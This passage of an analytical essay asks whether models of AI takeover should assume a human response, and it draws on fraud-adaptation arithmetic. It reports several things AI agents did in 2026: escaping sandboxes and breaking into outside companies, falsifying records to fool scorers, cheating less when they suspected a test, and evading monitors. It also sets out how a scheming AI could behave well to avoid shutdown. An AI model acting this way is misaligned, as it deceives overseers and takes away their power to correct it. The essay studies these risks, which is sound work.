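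Listing adaptation costs separately can change the decision. Full adaptation leads to the fewest successful attacks, but it costs slightly more in total than waiting three years, because defenders would pay for the countermeasure while there was still little to block. In this example, the best time to introduce it is after about 23 months. This calculation makes sense for fraud, where people can compare losses and costs in money. It would be a bad way to decide when to start preparing for a pandemic, since nobody knows when the first month will be. Some harms from adaptation, such as lost trust or unanswered calls, are also hard to express in money, and the modeller should describe them in words instead of leaving them out.

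The lagged estimate should include counter-adaptation. Suppose that a year after the countermeasure arrives, attackers find a way to halve its effect, so it blocks only 40% of attacks. Successful attacks then rise from 20,400 to about 31,500. Fraud moves between categories, so the modeller should also estimate what attackers will switch to when an attack stops working.

Finally, each response in the model needs a named actor, a date and a source of money, so that readers can judge whether it is realistic. They can check "By 2028, banks will delay large first payments to new recipients, at their own expense" against the banks' plans and budgets, but "society will adapt" is too vague to check. If banks would pay for the delay but their customers bear the fraud losses, the modeller should expect banks to take longer to introduce it.

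## Should models of AI takeover assume that people will respond?

An AI takeover would happen if AI systems pursuing their own goals gained so much power that people could no longer stop or correct them. Banks that respond slowly to fraud can still reduce next year's losses, but people who respond too late to a takeover may not get a second chance. A model of takeover should therefore assume a response only if people would probably notice the danger while they could still act. In 2026, people noticed AI agents breaking into outside companies, and some of them responded within weeks. But those agents were bad at hiding what they did and had no way to prevent a response.

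### A threat that can plan around the response

Fraudsters also adapt to defences, but they can't make money without causing losses that alert their victims. An AI system seeking control would not need to do visible harm until it was ready to succeed. If it expected people to shut it down after a serious incident, it would have a reason to behave well until then. Two of Schubert's conditions for sleepwalking, speed and poor visibility, could then apply together.

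Endogenous models such as SEIRb assume that people can see the harm they respond to. A virus can't hide the deaths it causes, but AI agents can hide misconduct, and people respond only to what they detect. Suppose AI agents seriously misbehave 100 times in one year and people detect 80% of the cases. The next year there are 300 cases, but better concealment cuts detection to 20%. People would see 60 cases instead of 80 and might relax, although the real number had tripled.

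A takeover would be harder to conceal if it needed many steps. If checks had an independent 5% chance of exposing each step, a plan with 20 steps would have a 64% chance of exposure. At 0.5% per step, the chance would be about 10%. Weaker systems might also try something similar earlier and fail, which would give people a warning and some practice in responding.

### The case for expecting a strong response

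Many stories about AI catastrophe assume what Barnett (2023), in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, calls "an inattentive humanity", which fails to see the danger or does little about it. One of his examples is a story by Marius Hobbhahn in which someone uses AI to make a virus that kills about 1,000 people, a medical AI hacks a large computing cluster, and the public forgets each incident as quickly as it would an oil spill. Schubert had found this implausible. He argued that people understand oil spills, but would worry about what came next if a new and rapidly improving technology caused an incident.

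Barnett thought the events of 2023 supported Schubert. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain had organised a summit, and leading scientists had publicly warned of extinction, while AI was still fairly harmless. He expected regulation to become stricter as AI became more powerful. He argued that people think ahead, often listen to experts, and do not want to be killed. He also expected capabilities to grow noticeably over years, which would give researchers time to demonstrate and study failures.

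That last expectation separates him from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk. In 2011 Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement building an AI that learned to reprogram itself, so society would have had almost nothing to react to before the end. Barnett considers this scenario, taken literally, very unlikely now.

He gave a 60–90% probability that the United States would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models before 2035. Regulators might require developers to test a model in a simulation, question it after altering its weights, or have a second model act as a lie detector. He did not claim that these methods would always work.

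Barnett worried more about bad rules than about missing ones. He cited a 1998 US copyright law that banned breaking digital locks even when people weren't infringing copyright, and may have discouraged security research. Governments can also withdraw their responses. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, so rules did not tighten steadily after the burst of activity in 2023.

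### The case that a response won't be enough

Rob Bensinger (2023) had argued six months earlier, in *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment*, that the case for catastrophe doesn't require a passive society. His argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. He makes strong claims about how hard it is to align such a system with its developers' intentions and to keep others from deploying a dangerous one, but only weak claims about people. For example, he thinks that if 50 large AI companies could use dangerous AGI, at least one would. If each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be 92%. Even at 1% each, it would be about 40%.

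Bensinger leaves open whether people will panic and ban things. He thinks panic might gain five years, or 20 if things went amazingly well, but he would expect catastrophe even then because somebody would still have to solve the alignment problem. How much the extra time helps depends on how hard that problem is. Over 20 years, researchers would have a 64% chance of solving it if their chance each year were 5%, but only an 18% chance if it were 1%.

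Schubert objected that nine of Bensinger's ten reasons for expecting catastrophe were about AI and only one was about society's response. He thought this was fine for a warning but not for a prediction. He also suggested that nobody should be very confident of doom if the outcome depends on society's response and nobody knows what that response will be. The philanthropist Dustin Moskovitz thought the argument was almost more about sociology than computer science.

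Bensinger agreed that uncertainty about society was one of his main reasons for hope. But he thought the response would have to be so large and unusual that he could be fairly confident people would fall short, even without knowing what they would do. Suppose the strength of the response is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. People fail 30% of the time if a strength of 30 is enough and 95% of the time if 95 is needed, although the forecaster is equally uncertain about their behaviour in both cases.

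This is a good reply to anyone who says only that people will respond. It also shows that a modeller has to estimate how strong a response would be enough. Evidence that governments take AI seriously can't settle that, since it depends mostly on how hard the technical problems are.

Barnett has since given a reason to think a smaller response might be enough. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he finds it persuasive that judging work is usually easier than producing it. If so, people should be able to tell when an AI slightly smarter than they are is doing something bad, and train it accordingly. That AI could then help them align the next one. This argument depends on people being able to see what the AI has done and why.

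Toner recommends adaptation for dealing with misuse but is "much less sanguine" about using it against takeover. She points out that people have long experience with new tools falling into the wrong hands, but none with machines more capable than themselves. Her adaptation buffer may also be missing, because the frontier model would itself be the attacker in a takeover. Developers would have only the time between building the model and giving it enough freedom to act.

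### How people responded in 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

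Other organisations then disclosed incidents of their own. On 30 July, Anthropic described three cases in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during tests. In August it found a fourth. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on 4 August that a Claude model went beyond its task in one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says this happened in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

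The table lists the main responses that followed.

| Date | Response | Result by early December |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August | METR publishes its investigation of the OpenAI agents | A public account of their behaviour |
| 1 October | AISI reports new security controls | Tighter internet limits and live monitoring in its own tests |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces employee-like access for six METR staff | Outsiders can examine its work and publish reports |
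| Mid-November | OpenAI announces agreements with four outside assessors | Similar access, within an agreed scope |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | A request for court orders |
| 30 November | Britain calls for an international compact on human control of AI | A proposal for its G20 presidency in 2027 |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations | Requests for information only |

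AISI's changes are the clearest example of measures that reduced risk. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident and resumed most of its testing only after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering how it designs tests. OpenAI said in August that it was taking similar steps, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). These steps address the direct cause, so they probably make a repeat less likely. But METR's investigators had no mandate to check OpenAI's safeguards or its planned fixes.

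OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, though the investigators say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted the law to require independent investigations of serious incidents, like those that follow plane crashes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has asked companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate their root causes.

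The legal responses have mostly not yet changed what anyone does. California is suing to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who replied that the lawsuit seems to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified. The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions in October, which *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes as the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules.

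The Commission may open formal investigations in December or January, and it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. But Stanciuc (2026) notes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the AI Act exempts research and that legal experts doubt it covers incidents during testing. This is close to the failure Barnett feared, because legislators acted before the incidents but may have exempted the activity that caused them.

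Overall, the public record fits Barnett's expectations better than Hobbhahn's story. AI agents hacked other companies, and more than four months later governments on both sides of the Atlantic were still pursuing the matter. The record doesn't refute Bensinger, who never said that people would ignore such incidents.

### Why these were easy cases

Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, observes that current AI systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misconduct from human reviewers, which has made it much easier to notice. In one case he cites, OpenAI's monitoring software flagged an agent within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. The run ended two and a half hours after the review began. That delay did not matter much here, but it might if an agent could copy itself to computers outside the company's control.

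Some incidents took far longer to find. The fourth Anthropic case dated from January 2026 and went unnoticed for about seven months. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff found them while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

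The public also can't respond to incidents that a company doesn't disclose. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those cases. If that is right, the public could respond to only about a third of the cases OpenAI knew about.

The agents' aims also made them easier to catch. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They looked for ways to falsify records of their own actions, but mainly to fool the automated scorer. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained such falsifications, all small. An agent that wanted to mislead people could use the same methods against investigators.

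Incidents that people never discover can't appear in this evidence, just as a technology that people abandon seldom appears in studies of adaptation. The events of 2026 are good evidence that people respond when they catch AI systems misbehaving and can still stop them, but very little evidence about a system that can avoid being caught or keep people from stopping it.

### Models that suspect a test

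Developers hope to get a warning before release by putting a model in situations where it could misbehave and watching what it does. This works only if the model would behave the same way outside the test. In AISI's pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning.

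A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic uses a stricter measure, which counts a case only if the model's internal activity suggests that test awareness shaped a choice. That measure counted 43% of automated audits of Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company published little or nothing about how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

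A small experiment suggests that the change can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when told at the start of the instructions that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same statement barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, a developer using recognisable tests could underestimate cheating by a factor of about five.

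The problem extends beyond American companies. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

Test awareness also makes bad results easier to dismiss, because if a model attacks someone in a test, its developer can say that it thought the victim was imaginary. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran simulated versions of the AISI incident and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model seems to believe it is in a simulation.

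Barnett's first suggestion for uncovering deception was to test models in a simulation. That method is becoming less reliable, with about eight years left before his forecast's deadline. Regulators could still use his other suggestions, such as examining a model's internal activity, but a law that required only simulated tests might reassure people without protecting them.

Monitoring a model while it works offers another chance of a warning, but that is getting harder too. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. One is models' need to reason in writing, where a monitor can read it. Without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes.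 The previous best result was on problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

AISI also asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while monitoring software checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all its runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

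### Putting a response into a takeover model

A takeover model can include a human response without assuming that it will come in time. Let *q* be the chance that people get a clear warning while they can still act, and *r* the chance that their response is then good enough to prevent the takeover. The chance that a response prevents the takeover is *q × r*, which is 56% if *q* is 80% and *r* is 70%. If better concealment cuts *q* to 30%, that chance falls to 21%, even though people are just as willing and able to respond once warned.

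Barnett's evidence is mostly about *r*, because it shows governments and companies acting once they see a problem. Bensinger thinks *r* is low because the task is so hard. The findings on test awareness and monitoring are reasons to lower *q*, and suggest that a modeller shouldn't use the same *q* for every generation of AI. A value based on the incidents of 2026 would probably be too high for more capable systems.

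Anthropic already makes a distinction of this kind in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). It judges that catastrophic harm from known misalignment is "likely to be mitigated", but that harm from unknown and pervasive misalignment is only "somewhat likely" to be. It also treats reversible and irreversible threats separately, and acknowledges as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than it believes.

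A threat model should have a separate term for precautions that work without a warning. A sandbox with no internet connection limits an AI whether or not anyone suspects it, but only if the sandbox works, and OpenAI's failed in July. As with the first engineered pandemic, a modeller should count only precautions that are already in place.

Developers can partly measure *q* by telling models to misbehave and counting how often monitors notice, as AISI did with its sandboxes. The result will probably be too optimistic, because a model following instructions to escape has to try during the test, while one with its own plans could wait until nobody was likely to be watching.
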